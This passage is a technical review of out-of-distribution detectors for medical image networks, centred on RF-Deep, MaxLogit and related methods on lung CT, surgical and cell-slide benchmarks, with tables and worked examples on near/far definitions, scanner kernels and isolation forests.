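A near/far split based on some detectors' results may not hold for others. In the ImageNet tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 91.2% on iNaturalist, a far-OOD set, and 80.4% on NINCO, a near-OOD set. MDSEns, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers, did better on NINCO (60.7%) than on iNaturalist (56.4%).

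Gutbrod and colleagues used their own judgment to decide how far each dataset in the medical benchmarks differs from the training data, and they count CT scans as near-OOD for the network trained on brain MRI. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan use a rule that depends only on body part. A hospital can apply that rule more easily, but it does not measure how different a scan is to the network.

A fourth definition separates content from appearance. In the first version of *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD data differ from the training data only in content, while far-OOD data also have an obviously different style. *COOkeD* (2025) uses the same definition. By this standard, the chest outliers in the RF-Deep study are not purely near-OOD, because they come from other collections and the embolism scans also differ in the timing of the contrast dye.

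Even standard near-OOD tests may be easier than some real cases. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proposes "adjacent" OOD tests, in which familiar and unfamiliar images share as many features as possible. One example is the same face with a different expression. A medical equivalent would be scans of the same patient on the same machine before and after a disease develops.

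### Why a change of appearance helps

If an outlier differs in both content and appearance, a detector can catch it using only one of them. Suppose a network has one feature that responds to content and another that responds to appearance, and they vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. Near outliers differ from familiar images by 1.5 on the content feature. Far outliers differ by the same amount on the content feature and also by 3 on the appearance feature.

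| Features the detector uses | AUROC on near outliers | AUROC on far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | 86% | 86% |
| Appearance only | 50% | 98% |
| Both, with the best weights | 86% | 99% |

The detector that uses only appearance is useless on near outliers but almost perfect on far ones, so an excellent far-OOD result is weak evidence that a detector detects unfamiliar content.

Near-OOD data may overlap with ID data, which limits every detector. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), a theoretical paper, notes that detection becomes harder when the two are not guaranteed to be separate.

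### Attempts to measure nearness

The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes near and far by distance from the training data in feature space. This definition depends on which network supplies the features. If researchers used the features of the network under test, near cases would be hard for a distance-based detector almost by definition.

One solution is to measure distance with a separate network. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used CLIP, a model trained on paired images and text. For each set of outliers, they calculated four distances from the training data. Two compare the overall distributions of image features, one measures the angle to the nearest class average, and one compares the images with text descriptions of the classes. They then used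 a clustering algorithm to sort the outlier sets into near, mid and far groups.

Whether outliers count as near, mid or far depends on the training data as well as on the outliers themselves. Photographs of house numbers were "mid" for networks trained on CIFAR but "far" for those trained on Tiny ImageNet. The ordering of datasets was fairly stable across three versions of CLIP, with rank correlations of at least 0.83 for three of the distances. The text-based distance was unstable, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier never used it alone. On ImageNet, the same procedure selected two groups rather than three.

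These distances describe whole datasets, which can hide difficult individual images. One of the four, the Fréchet distance, compares the averages and spreads of two sets of features. For a single normally distributed feature, its square is

$$d^2 = (m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the averages and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the standard deviations. Suppose familiar images have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one set of outliers, every image comes from a distribution centred on 3 with the same standard deviation. In another, half the images are centred on 6 and half have exactly the same distribution as the familiar images.

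| Outliers | Average | Standard deviation | Squared Fréchet distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All centred on 3 | 3 | 1 | 9.0 | 98% |
| Half on 0, half on 6 | 3 | 3.16 | 13.7 | 75% |

The second set is farther away by this measure but much harder to detect. (The formula assumes normal distributions, but researchers apply it to real features that may not be normal.)

In object detection, *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) divides outliers for a network trained on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, into near and far by the kinds of object they contain. Outliers for a second network, trained on driving scenes, are less similar to its training images, as measured with CLIP. The benchmark calls these outliers "farther" based on both this similarity and the detection results.

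Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that the best detector can change with distance. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near outliers, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as distance increased. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores mostly measured how much of an input's features a model of the training features fails to reproduce. Nobody has applied this method to the lung scans. CLIP was trained mostly on ordinary photographs and captions, so its distances between CT scans might not reflect medically important differences.

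### The gap between near and far on lung scans

The table compares near and far cases for the lung network by averaging the main results separately over the two chest groups and the two abdominal groups. AUROC is in percent, and each gap is how many percentage points lower it is on the chest scans than on the abdominal scans, calculated before rounding.

| Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | AUROC gap | FPR95 gap |
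|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSoftmax | 87.6 | 95.1 | 7.6 | 15.1 |
| MaxLogit | 89.0 | 94.7 | 5.7 | 16.3 |
| Energy | 88.9 | 94.7 | 5.7 | 17.7 |
| RF-Radiomics | 90.0 | 96.2 | 6.2 | 21.1 |
| MD-Deep | 85.9 | 99.2 | 13.3 | 48.9 |
| RF-Deep | 94.6 | 100.0 | 5.5 | 20.3 |

MaxLogit and RF-Deep have similar average gaps in AUROC, at 5.7 and 5.5 points respectively. Across individual groups, the gaps range from 4.2 to 7.1 points for MaxLogit and from 4.2 to 6.7 for RF-Deep. These figures do not support Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's claim that MaxLogit's gap of 7–8% is more than twice RF-Deep's gap of 3.5–6.7%. Measured by FPR95, RF-Deep has the larger gap.

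RF-Deep is still more accurate than MaxLogit on every group. The gap between a detector's far and near scores is a poor measure of robustness, because a detector that guessed at random would score 50% on both and have a gap of zero. RF-Deep scores 100% on far outliers, so its gap is 100% minus its score on near outliers.

The gap also changes with how RF-Deep is used. It rises to 6.8 points in the ensemble mode, which Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan recommend as the default. In a separate test of the single forests, they gave the maximum OOD score to scans in which the network found no tumour. This raised the average AUROC on chest scans to 95.8% and lowered it on abdominal scans to 99.4%, which narrowed the gap to 3.6 points. They did not report the same calculation for MaxLogit.

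Far-OOD scores near 100% also do not distinguish good detectors from poor ones. MD-Deep scored 99.2% on both abdominal groups but was the least accurate of the six detectors on the chest groups. A hospital that tested only for misrouted abdominal scans would have found almost no difference between MD-Deep and RF-Deep. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan call the far-OOD results a "sanity check".

MD-Deep beat MaxLogit on abdominal scans and lost to it on chest scans. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) reports a similar pattern on ImageNet, where MaxLogit was competitive on near outliers but weak on far ones, and the Mahalanobis distance had trouble with near outliers. Rakotoarivony attributes this to near outliers often lying close to the boundaries between classes, where a classifier is uncertain. Far from the training data, the classifier can become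 overconfident, but the distance still increases. The pattern did not hold on the brain scans in OpenMIBOOD, where the Mahalanobis distance was far better than MaxLogit even on near outliers.

### Embolisms with small false tumours

The size of the predicted tumour strongly affects near-OOD detection with the ensemble. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan looked separately at scans in which the network predicted no more than 4.32 cubic centimetres of tumour. This is the volume of a ball about 2 cm across, or 0.2% of each block that RF-Deep examines.

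| Scans with a small predicted tumour | Missed by the ensemble | Missed by the matching forest |
|---|---|---|
| Embolism | 69% | 6% |
| COVID-negative | 54% | 17% |

In contrast, RF-Deep missed none of the 33 kidney cancer scans or 27 healthy-pancreas scans with small predicted tumours. Their average OOD probabilities were between 0.82 and 0.93. The abdomen around a false tumour looks unlike a chest, whatever the tumour's size. With so few scans, a true miss rate of a few percent is still possible, but the difference from the chest scans is clear.

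Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan suggest that small detections produce less distinctive features. Among embolism scans, larger predicted tumours tended to get higher OOD probabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.48 for the matching forest and 0.39 for the ensemble. But less distinctive features cannot be the whole explanation, because the matching forest used the same features and missed only 6% of the small embolism cases.

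Much of the loss probably comes from averaging, because low scores from the two abdominal forests can offset a high score from the matching one. The small chest cases averaged an OOD probability of about 0.67 with the matching forests and 0.45 with the ensemble. The ensemble's 93.7% AUROC on embolism scans does not reveal this problem because AUROC does not depend on one threshold.

For COVID-negative scans, the correlation between predicted tumour volume and the ensemble's score was only 0.16 and not statistically significant, so the role of size is less certain. The ensemble may therefore also miss many of these scans when the predicted tumours are larger.

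Similar misses occurred on two groups of chest scans that none of the forests had trained on. RF-Deep missed 64% of the small cases among patients with COVID-19 and 9 of 13 among patients with breast cancer. Training on the disease being tested seems to matter most when the false tumour is small.

### When far-OOD images are harder

OpenMIBOOD's surgical benchmark shows that an image can be far from the training data to a surgeon but not to the network. The network classifies instruments used in gallbladder surgery. The table gives AUROC in percent from Gutbrod and colleagues, and lists the near-OOD groups in order of increasing difference from the training data.

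| Images | Label | ViM | Mahalanobis, last layer | MaxLogit | MDSEns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery, other instruments | Near | 68.4 | 58.3 | 60.8 | 96.7 |
| Colorectal surgery | Near | 83.3 | 76.4 | 45.4 | 94.8 |
| Robotic kidney surgery on pigs | Near | 91.7 | 94.8 | 14.4 | 99.9 |
| Bowel polyps | Far | 50.0 | 40.2 | 27.4 | 100.0 |
| Cataract surgery | Far | 60.6 | 62.8 | 41.3 | 97.0 |

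ViM, which combines features with logits, improved as the near-OOD images became less familiar but performed near chance on the far-OOD polyp images. Its average AUROC was 81.1% on near-OOD images and 55.3% on far-OOD ones. MaxLogit, by contrast, became less accurate as the near-OOD images changed more.

Nearly all the polyp images lack instruments, and training a network to recognise instruments does little to make it represent the tissue behind them. Its last-layer features may therefore be much the same for a polyp image as for an ordinary image without an instrument. MDSEns separates the two kinds of image almost perfectly, which suggests that earlier layers still contain information that distinguishes them.

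Surgical smoke gives more evidence that the network's task matters. MDSEns had an AUROC of 84.4% on images with heavy smoke but only 45.7% on images with medium smoke, in which the instrument remains clearly visible. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that medium smoke often appears away from the instrument, where the classifier pays little attention. (They write that Residual coped better with medium smoke than ViM, but their detailed results give 39.1% for Residual and 63.6% for ViM.)

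For the lung network, body part is probably a better guide to difficulty, because the organs around a predicted tumour strongly affect the features. But the surgical results show that this may not hold for other networks. If a network processed only small patches of tissue, scans of another organ might be much harder to detect as out-of-distribution.

### Scanner changes versus disease changes

OpenMIBOOD's cell benchmark comes close to separating appearance from content. All the images outside the far-OOD group are microscope slides with the same type of stain. Some show the same cancer as the training data but were taken with a different scanner, some show a different cancer but come from the same scanner and hospital, and some differ in both cancer and imaging. The table averages the AUROCs that Gutbrod and colleagues report for each group.

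| Difference from the training data | MDSEns | Mahalanobis, last layer | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, same cancer | 99.2 | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Cancer, same scanner and hospital | 72.6 | 58.1 | 57.6 |
| Cancer and imaging | 99.5 | 65.3 | 56.2 |
| Other cell samples and stains (far-OOD) | 100.0 | 90.9 | 83.0 |

MDSEns detected a new scanner almost perfectly even when the cancer stayed the same. A hospital using it to catch unfamiliar cancers would therefore get many false alarms from ordinary slides after buying a new scanner.

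The two detectors based on the last layer or its logits did poorly on every group except far-OOD. Their poor detection of scans from new scanners might be an advantage if the classifier still worked on those scans, but they also missed the new cancers.

MDSEns may rely on appearance partly because of the labelled outliers used to set its layer weights. In five of the seven near-OOD groups, the imaging changed along with the cancer, so weighting layers that respond to imaging helped separate most of the examples. RF-Deep also learns from groups that differ in both disease and imaging, so tests with new scanners are important.

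### How far can brightness alone go?

*Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) describes a simple detector, called intensity histogram features, that uses only the brightness of a scan. It counts the voxels in each brightness range and uses these counts as features to compute the scan's Mahalanobis distance from the training scans. The method came second in the whole-scan track of a 2022 competition on detecting unusual medical scans.

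A histogram contains no information about position. Shuffling every voxel in a chest scan would make the organs unrecognisable but leave the histogram unchanged. A histogram can still distinguish a chest from an abdomen, because a chest contains much more air. Contrast dye and scanner settings also change the histogram.

*Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk et al., 2023) tested the method in a larger comparison on CT and MRI scans. The outliers included scans from other devices, artificially corrupted scans, unfamiliar diseases and other organs.

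| Detector | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Intensity histograms | 25% |
| Best method designed for segmentation | 31% |
| Best general method | 59% |

On average, the histogram did six points better than the best specialised method. The comparison may favour it somewhat, because the same researchers developed the histogram method and designed the tests, and because many of the outliers differed in appearance, which a histogram measures directly. Even so, if a complex detector cannot beat a histogram on such data, there is no evidence from these tests that it recognises anything more than brightness.

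Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan did not include a brightness histogram in their comparison, so a useful control would be a random forest trained on histograms from the same labelled scans as RF-Deep. It might well match RF-Deep on abdominal scans, where one encoder stage was already enough. Its accuracy on embolism scans would show how much of RF-Deep's result could come from differences in brightness, including those caused by contrast dye.

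### Tests that separate appearance from content

Researchers can also build test sets that differ from the training data in only one way. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduced the set of near outliers that Li and colleagues used. Its photographs show new classes but otherwise look as similar to ImageNet as possible, so a detector cannot do well merely by recognising a different style of photograph.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) labels 11,355 medical and industrial images by the colour of a visible artefact, such as an ink mark, and then creates copies in which only the artefact's colour differs. If the detector's score changes between an image and its copy, the change must come from the colour and not from differences between hospitals or collections.

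The study links detection to the network's region of interest, the part of the image it uses for its task. This fits the surgical results, in which smoke away from the instruments was hard to detect. A comparable test for the lung scans would be to change the brightness of the contrast dye in an embolism scan and leave the clot in place. If RF-Deep's score then fell to that of a lung cancer scan, the forest would be relying on the dye.

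## What happens with outliers or scanners the forest never saw?

RF-Deep is less accurate on types of outliers that were missing from its training set. In the main test with such outliers, its AUROC on chest scans stayed about two points above MaxLogit's, but its advantage in FPR95 disappeared on COVID-negative scans. An unfamiliar make of scanner caused few false alarms, but one unfamiliar group of image-processing settings caused them on about 43% of ordinary lung cancer scans.

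### Why an unfamiliar scan can land among familiar ones

The leaves of a decision tree divide the feature space into boxes. Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* that the boxes at the edge extend without limit beyond the training data, so even an input far from that data gets the class proportions of the training examples in its box. *Progression* (2024) describes the same behaviour in regression, where a random forest fitted to 1,000 simulated points predicted constant values outside their range.

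Suppose lung cancer scans have values between 0 and 1 on each of two unrelated features, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The first batch of training outliers has values between 2 and 3 on feature 1 and between 0 and 1 on feature 2. A tree needs only the test "is feature 1 at most 1.5?" to separate the classes perfectly. If a second batch of outliers is added with these ranges swapped, the tree also needs the test "is feature 2 at most 1.5?".

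| New scan | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | OOD probability, first batch only | OOD probability, both batches | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lung cancer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Like the first batch | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Very high on feature 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Very low on feature 1 | −10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 42 |

The last scan is the farthest from the lung cancer data, yet both trees score it as a typical lung cancer scan. Its score would be the same at −10,000. Training on a batch of outliers helps the trees detect only scans on the same side of the lung cancer data as that batch. RF-Deep trains on four kinds of outlier, but its 1,488 features give 2,976 sides, one above and one below the lung cancer data on each feature.

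Real scans should be easier than this, because a disease or a different organ changes many features at once. An unfamiliar disease that shifts a hundred features will probably push some of them past thresholds the forest learned from other outliers.

An unfamiliar scan can also get an intermediate score. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, illustrate this with gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. An unfamiliar input may land in a leaf with a mixture of classes, which gives a probability near 0.5. Most leaves in RF-Deep contain one class, but its trees can disagree, which also gives an intermediate score. A score of 0.45 is higher than most lung cancer scans get, so it lowers AUROC only slightly. But at a threshold of 0.5 the scan is still accepted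 as in-distribution, as many embolism scans with small false tumours were.

Some forests do not make confident predictions far from their training data. Dey and colleagues replace the constant score in each box with a bell-shaped density that fades with distance, and add a small constant so that distant predictions return to the overall class proportions. *The Mondrian Process for Machine Learning* (2015) describes forests with random cuts that also do this. If RF-Deep worked this way, a very distant scan would score about 0.5, because the forest trains on roughly equal numbers of ID and OOD scans. A score of 0.5 is safer than 0 but does not clearly flag the scan as OOD.

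Another approach is to surround the familiar data with artificial outliers. Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2026) tested this in *phepy* by training a small neural network on toy problems. In one, the familiar points had ten features, one of which always had the same value. The network did not learn to recognise this pattern from randomly scattered outliers, because they could overlap with the familiar points. Outliers placed just beyond the familiar data gave a tighter boundary. RF-Deep uses only real outliers, so its boundary depends on which scans a hospital collects.

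### Leaving out one group of outliers

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan measured the effect of a missing group by training on lung cancer scans and three of the four outlier groups, then testing on the fourth. The table compares the results with those of the matching forest and the ensemble. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, in percent.

| Detector | Embolism | COVID-negative | Kidney cancer | Healthy pancreas |
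|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Deep, matching forest | 95.8 / 15.2 | 93.3 / 25.5 | 100.0 / 0.1 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| RF-Deep, ensemble | 93.7 / 19.9 | 92.8 / 32.7 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| RF-Deep, test group left out | 91.2 / 25.7 | 91.0 / 43.2 | 99.8 / 0.7 | 100.0 / 0.2 |
| MaxLogit | 88.8 / 40.0 | 89.3 / 41.6 | 95.9 / 18.1 | 93.5 / 30.9 |

One of the ensemble's four forests has trained on each group in this table, so only the third row tests unseen groups.

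Training the forest without embolism scans cuts RF-Deep's AUROC lead over MaxLogit on those scans from 7.0 points to 2.4. Leaving out COVID-negative scans cuts its lead on them from 4.0 points to 1.7 and makes its FPR95 slightly worse than MaxLogit's. MaxLogit's AUROC lies inside RF-Deep's 95% interval on both groups (85.5 to 95.3 for embolism and 84.4 to 94.8 for COVID-negative), so the AUROC results do not establish a lead on either. RF-Deep's lower FPR95 on embolism scans is stronger evidence that some of its advantage carries over to outliers missing from its training.

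The other outliers were still useful. RF-Deep's AUROC remained higher than that of MD-Deep, which uses no outliers, by 3.9 points on embolism scans and 6.5 points on COVID-negative scans.

This test is less demanding than it looks, because each missing group is similar to one of the other three. The forest still trains on COVID-negative chest scans when embolism scans are left out, and on healthy abdomens when kidney cancer scans are left out. Leaving out both chest groups would show whether a forest trained only on abdominal outliers can recognise an unfamiliar chest disease. The near-perfect abdominal results have the same limitation.

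AUROC and FPR95 also do not reflect the practical difficulty of choosing a threshold. Both metrics use the scores of the test outliers, and FPR95 may set its threshold from them. A hospital has no examples of a disease it did not anticipate, so it would have to use a threshold chosen for other outliers.

Scans in which the network finds no tumour can be flagged as OOD without prior examples. Giving them the maximum OOD score raised the ensemble's AUROC on COVID-negative scans from 92.8% to 95.0% and lowered its FPR95 from 32.7% to 26.1%. This rule should work equally well for an unseen disease if the network finds no tumour in as many of those scans.

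### Two blinded datasets

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan also kept two chest datasets out of all training: 110 scans of patients with COVID-19 and 66 scans of patients with breast cancer. They tested only the ensemble on these.

| Detector | COVID-positive: AUROC | COVID-positive: FPR95 | Breast cancer: AUROC | Breast cancer: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSoftmax | 89.4 | 36.3 | 91.9 | 34.6 |
| MaxLogit | 89.9 | 32.8 | 94.3 | 23.2 |
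| Energy | 89.5 | 32.6 | 94.3 | 22.9 |
| RF-Radiomics | 88.4 | 35.7 | 96.9 | 8.0 |
| MD-Deep | 71.2 | 95.9 | 96.4 | 9.8 |
| RF-Deep | 94.7 | 25.9 | 97.3 | 9.8 |

RF-Deep has the highest AUROC on both datasets, but the breast cancer result is weak evidence that its training on outliers transfers. MD-Deep did almost as well without any outliers, and RF-Radiomics came within 0.4 points and had a lower FPR95. With 66 patients, differences this small are little evidence that one detector is better than another. The breast cancer scans seem to differ from the lung cancer scans in ways that several kinds of detector can pick up. They are also an institutional collection, so some of the differences may come from how the institution acquires its scans.

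The COVID-positive result is more informative because MD-Deep did badly there. It would have had to flag nearly every lung cancer scan to catch 95% of the outliers. RF-Deep's AUROC was 23.6 points higher with the same features, so the labelled outliers must have helped greatly, even though none of them were COVID-19 scans.

However, the COVID-positive scans are closely related to one of the training groups. Both sets come from RICORD, a collaboration that includes the Radiological Society of North America, according to Frederick National Laboratory's *Chest CT scans*. RF-Deep was trained on RICORD's control set of CT scans from patients who tested negative for COVID-19, then tested on the set from patients who tested positive, which was treated as "blinded".

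The two sets may include scans from some of the same hospitals. The Cancer Imaging Archive lists the positive scans as coming from four international sites, with any scanning protocol allowed, and Imaging Data Commons' *Collection MIDRC-RICORD-1B* also describes the negative scans as coming from international sites. If the hospitals overlap, a forest that had learned to recognise their scanners would do well on both sets. The patients may also have similar lung inflammation, in which case the forest could be applying what it learned about disease, as intended.

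One test would be to remove the forest trained on COVID-negative scans and score the COVID-positive scans again. If AUROC stayed near 95%, the shared programme would not matter much. If it fell, either the disease or the scanner could be the cause, and only COVID-19 scans from an unrelated collection could show which.

### New scanners and reconstruction kernels

To measure false alarms on unfamiliar machines, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan removed one group of lung cancer scans, such as all those from GE scanners, from the training data. They then counted how many scans in that group the detector wrongly flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

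The groups differed in scanner maker, use of contrast dye and reconstruction kernel, which is a filter the scanner's software applies when turning raw X-ray measurements into an image. Soft kernels give smooth images with little noise, while sharp kernels preserve fine edges but leave more noise.

| Lung cancer scans missing from training | False alarms, single forests | False alarms, ensemble |
|---|---|---|
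| GE scanners | 9.1% | 1.3% |
| Siemens scanners | 10.2% | 2.5% |
| With contrast | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| Without contrast | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| Kernel group 1 | 43.7% | 42.7% |
| Kernel group 2 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Kernel group 3 | 3.7% | 1.5% |

Kernel group 1 contains GE's "standard" and "bone" kernels and the softer Siemens kernels (below B40). Forests trained without any lung cancer scans from this group flagged more than 40% of them. Varying the threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 changed the number of false alarms, but only this group had consistently high rates. The scans were worth keeping, because the lung network outlined tumours about as accurately with these kernels as with the others.

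The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 14.7% to 70.6% for the ensemble. Those limits match 5 and 24 scans out of 34, so the result probably depends on only 34 patients.

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan attribute the false alarms to "correlated acquisition factors", which they do not name, and not to the kernel itself. These would be other properties shared by scans made with these kernels, possibly slice thickness or radiation dose. Scanner maker and contrast are less likely to be enough on their own, since leaving out a whole category of either caused far fewer false alarms. Even if this explanation is right, the forest could still be using shortcuts. If slice thickness caused the false alarms, the forest would be reacting to how the scan was made instead of to the patient's disease.

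They also argue that the embolism collection contains at least ten different kernels, so the forest cannot recognise it by a single one. But two of the four kernels they give as examples, STANDARD and B30f, belong to kernel group 1. Removing the lung cancer scans in group 1 from training while keeping embolism scans made with those kernels could teach the forest that group 1 kernels indicate an outlier.

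Suppose 30% of lung cancer scans and 70% of outliers have smooth images, and the training set contains equal numbers of each class. A smooth training scan then has a 70% chance of being an outlier. If the smooth lung cancer scans are missing from the training set, every smooth training scan is an outlier, and a forest can flag all smooth images without making a mistake on them during training. That forest would then wrongly flag every smooth lung cancer scan it was given. These percentages are invented because Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan do not report how common each kernel is in each collection.

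The ensemble results fit this account. Averaging four forests removed most of the false alarms for scanner makers and contrast, which suggests that the forests made different mistakes. Averaging hardly helped with kernel group 1, so the forests must often have been wrong about the same scans. This would happen if some property distinguished the remaining lung cancer scans from all four groups of outliers.

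Several experiments could separate the explanations:

- Reconstruct the same patient's raw measurements with a soft and a sharp kernel. Any change in the OOD score would then come from the kernel, because everything else stays the same.
- Remove outliers with group 1 kernels from training along with the lung cancer scans. If the false alarms disappear, the forest had learned to associate those kernels, or something that accompanies them, with outliers.
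- Remove the same number of lung cancer scans at random, to check how many false alarms come simply from having fewer training examples.

The 20 familiar scans a hospital uses for training should include every kernel and protocol in routine use, and staff should recheck the false-alarm rate whenever the radiology department changes its settings.

### The case against outlier exposure

Li and colleagues argue that outlier exposure does not fix the basic problem with using a classifier as an OOD detector. The classifier still has only ID classes to choose from, so its output still measures uncertainty about the label. It also learns to give uncertain outputs only where the training outliers lie.

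They tested this with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and exposed to a varied set of other photographs. Detection improved on most sets of new objects but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. Exposure also made the network worse at its main task, lowering its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects with a changed appearance.

RF-Deep avoids both the mismatch and the loss of accuracy because its forest directly estimates whether a scan is ID or OOD, and the lung network's weights stay frozen. It is closer to another remedy that Li and colleagues consider, a classifier with an extra class for "anything else". They call this the most natural solution, but only if the training outliers are representative of those the classifier will be used on.

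In one example, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra outlier class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training used only two kinds of outlier, so the experiment shows how such a detector can fail, but not how often a well-trained one would.

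Feature selection creates a similar problem. Li and colleagues found that feature directions that suit one set of outliers can worsen detection of another, so a forest that selects features for embolism scans could neglect those that would reveal another disease. On the lung scans, the comparison with MD-Deep showed that training on some outliers helped more than this problem hurt.

Recent work agrees that the choice of outliers matters, though much of it doesn't test this. *BootOOD* (2025) warns that even carefully chosen outliers may not match the fine distinctions in a near-OOD task. *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns that training on outliers can bias a detector towards the types it has seen. Both papers give these warnings as part of the case for their own methods, which need no outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers commonly paste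 objects from general photo collections into street scenes, and that little research has examined how the choice of objects affects the results.

*RODEO* (2025) directly compares detectors trained with a fixed set of ImageNet photographs as outliers to detectors trained with outliers adapted to each dataset. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Familiar data | ImageNet outliers | Adapted outliers |
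|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| Head CT | 61.8 | 87.3 |
| Brain MRI | 69.3 | 76.3 |
| COVID-19 images | 62.7 | 79.6 |

The choice of training data made no difference for everyday photographs but a 25-point difference for head CT. ImageNet photographs look nothing like CT scans, so a detector can learn to reject them without learning anything about unusual CT scans. This supports training RF-Deep on real scans, and on chest scans in particular.

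Training on a broad set of outliers can still work very well. In Shah's experiment with apple leaves, all the detectors that trained on outliers used the same 1,600 general photographs, and none of the three test sets appeared in training.

| Use of the outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MaxSoftmax) | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Mixed with familiar images, without labels | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 |
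| Standard outlier exposure | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Fine-tuning of the energy score | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Separate OOD class | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The same outliers gave an AUROC on flowers ranging from 76.2% to 99.9%, so coverage is not the only thing that matters. Treating the outliers as a separate class, the design most like RF-Deep's, worked best. The second row is also relevant to hospitals, whose archives accumulate unlabelled scans. Even an unsorted mixture worked much better than using no outliers, although about half of Shah's mixture was outliers, a far higher share than a hospital archive would contain.

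These results may not carry over to lung scans. The familiar images are all close-ups of apple leaves from one collection, so "anything else" is unusually easy to define, and a network could partly rely on photographic style to tell them apart from other images. A collection of 1,600 varied photographs also spans a much wider range of images than four kinds of CT scan.

Accidental outliers are also easier to handle than deliberate evasion. *RODEO* includes tests on images slightly altered to mislead the detector, and accuracy fell in every comparison, often to well below chance. On the medical datasets, detectors trained on adapted outliers lost much less accuracy than those trained on ImageNet photographs. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan report no such tests for RF-Deep. They intend it to catch routing errors and unexpected diseases, where nobody is trying to deceive the detector.

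### Adding new failures as they appear

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan accept that no training set can cover every disease, and propose that hospitals start with the failures they can predict and add new ones as they occur. This answers Li and colleagues reasonably well for hospitals, where the same mistakes tend to recur, but less well for self-driving cars, their own example of a setting where the outliers are different each time.

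Someone has to notice a failure before it can become a training example. RF-Deep is least useful when a missed embolism scan comes with a plausible tumour outline, and staff are also most likely to overlook these cases. For a rare disease, collecting 20 scans could take years. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan acknowledge that examples may be unavailable early in deployment, before anyone has noticed a failure.

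Adding forests to the ensemble further dilutes the matching forest's score. If an unusual scan scores 0.9 on that forest and 0.3 on each of the others, its average falls from 0.45 with four forests to 0.36 with ten. The scan therefore becomes harder to catch at a fixed threshold as the hospital adds forests for more kinds of failure. A lower threshold might compensate, since averaging more forests should make lung cancer scans' scores less variable. The hospital could instead train one forest on all the outliers it has collected, but Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan do not compare such a forest with the full ensemble.

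## Can tree-based detectors work without labelled outliers?

The isolation forest, a tree-based detector, trains without labels, so a hospital could use it before collecting any outliers. But its accuracy varies a lot between datasets. It beat the Mahalanobis distance by 14 points of AUROC on skin-lesion images, and lost to a nearest-neighbour distance by 20 points on one fake-news dataset.

### How an isolation forest works

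An isolation forest, a method from 2008, chooses its splits at random, so it doesn't need the labelled examples of both classes that a classification forest uses to choose its splits. Each tree starts with a small random sample of the data, typically 256 examples. The algorithm picks a random feature, splits the sample at a random point between that feature's lowest and highest values, and repeats this on each part until every example is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit, typically eight splits.

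Unusual examples tend to end up alone after few cuts. The anomaly score compares an example's path length $h(x)$, the number of cuts it passes through, with the expected path length $c$:

$$S_{\text{isolation}}(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c},$$

where $\bar h(x)$ is the average over all trees. An example with an average path scores 0.5, and shorter paths give scores closer to 1.

Take five examples with one feature and the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The gap between 4 and 10 is two-thirds of the range, so the first random cut isolates the 10 two times out of three. Over many trees, the path length averages 2.66 cuts across the five values.

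| Value | Average number of cuts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.70 |

Here the unusual value was part of the training data. A post-hoc OOD detector usually trains only on familiar data, which makes the same method less effective. If the forest trains on 1, 2, 3 and 4, no cut can fall above 4. New values of 10 and 1,000 always land in the same leaf as 4 and get the same score, 0.56. An outlier therefore has to be extreme on several features at once to stand out from the most extreme familiar examples.

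### Early tests on features and on outputs

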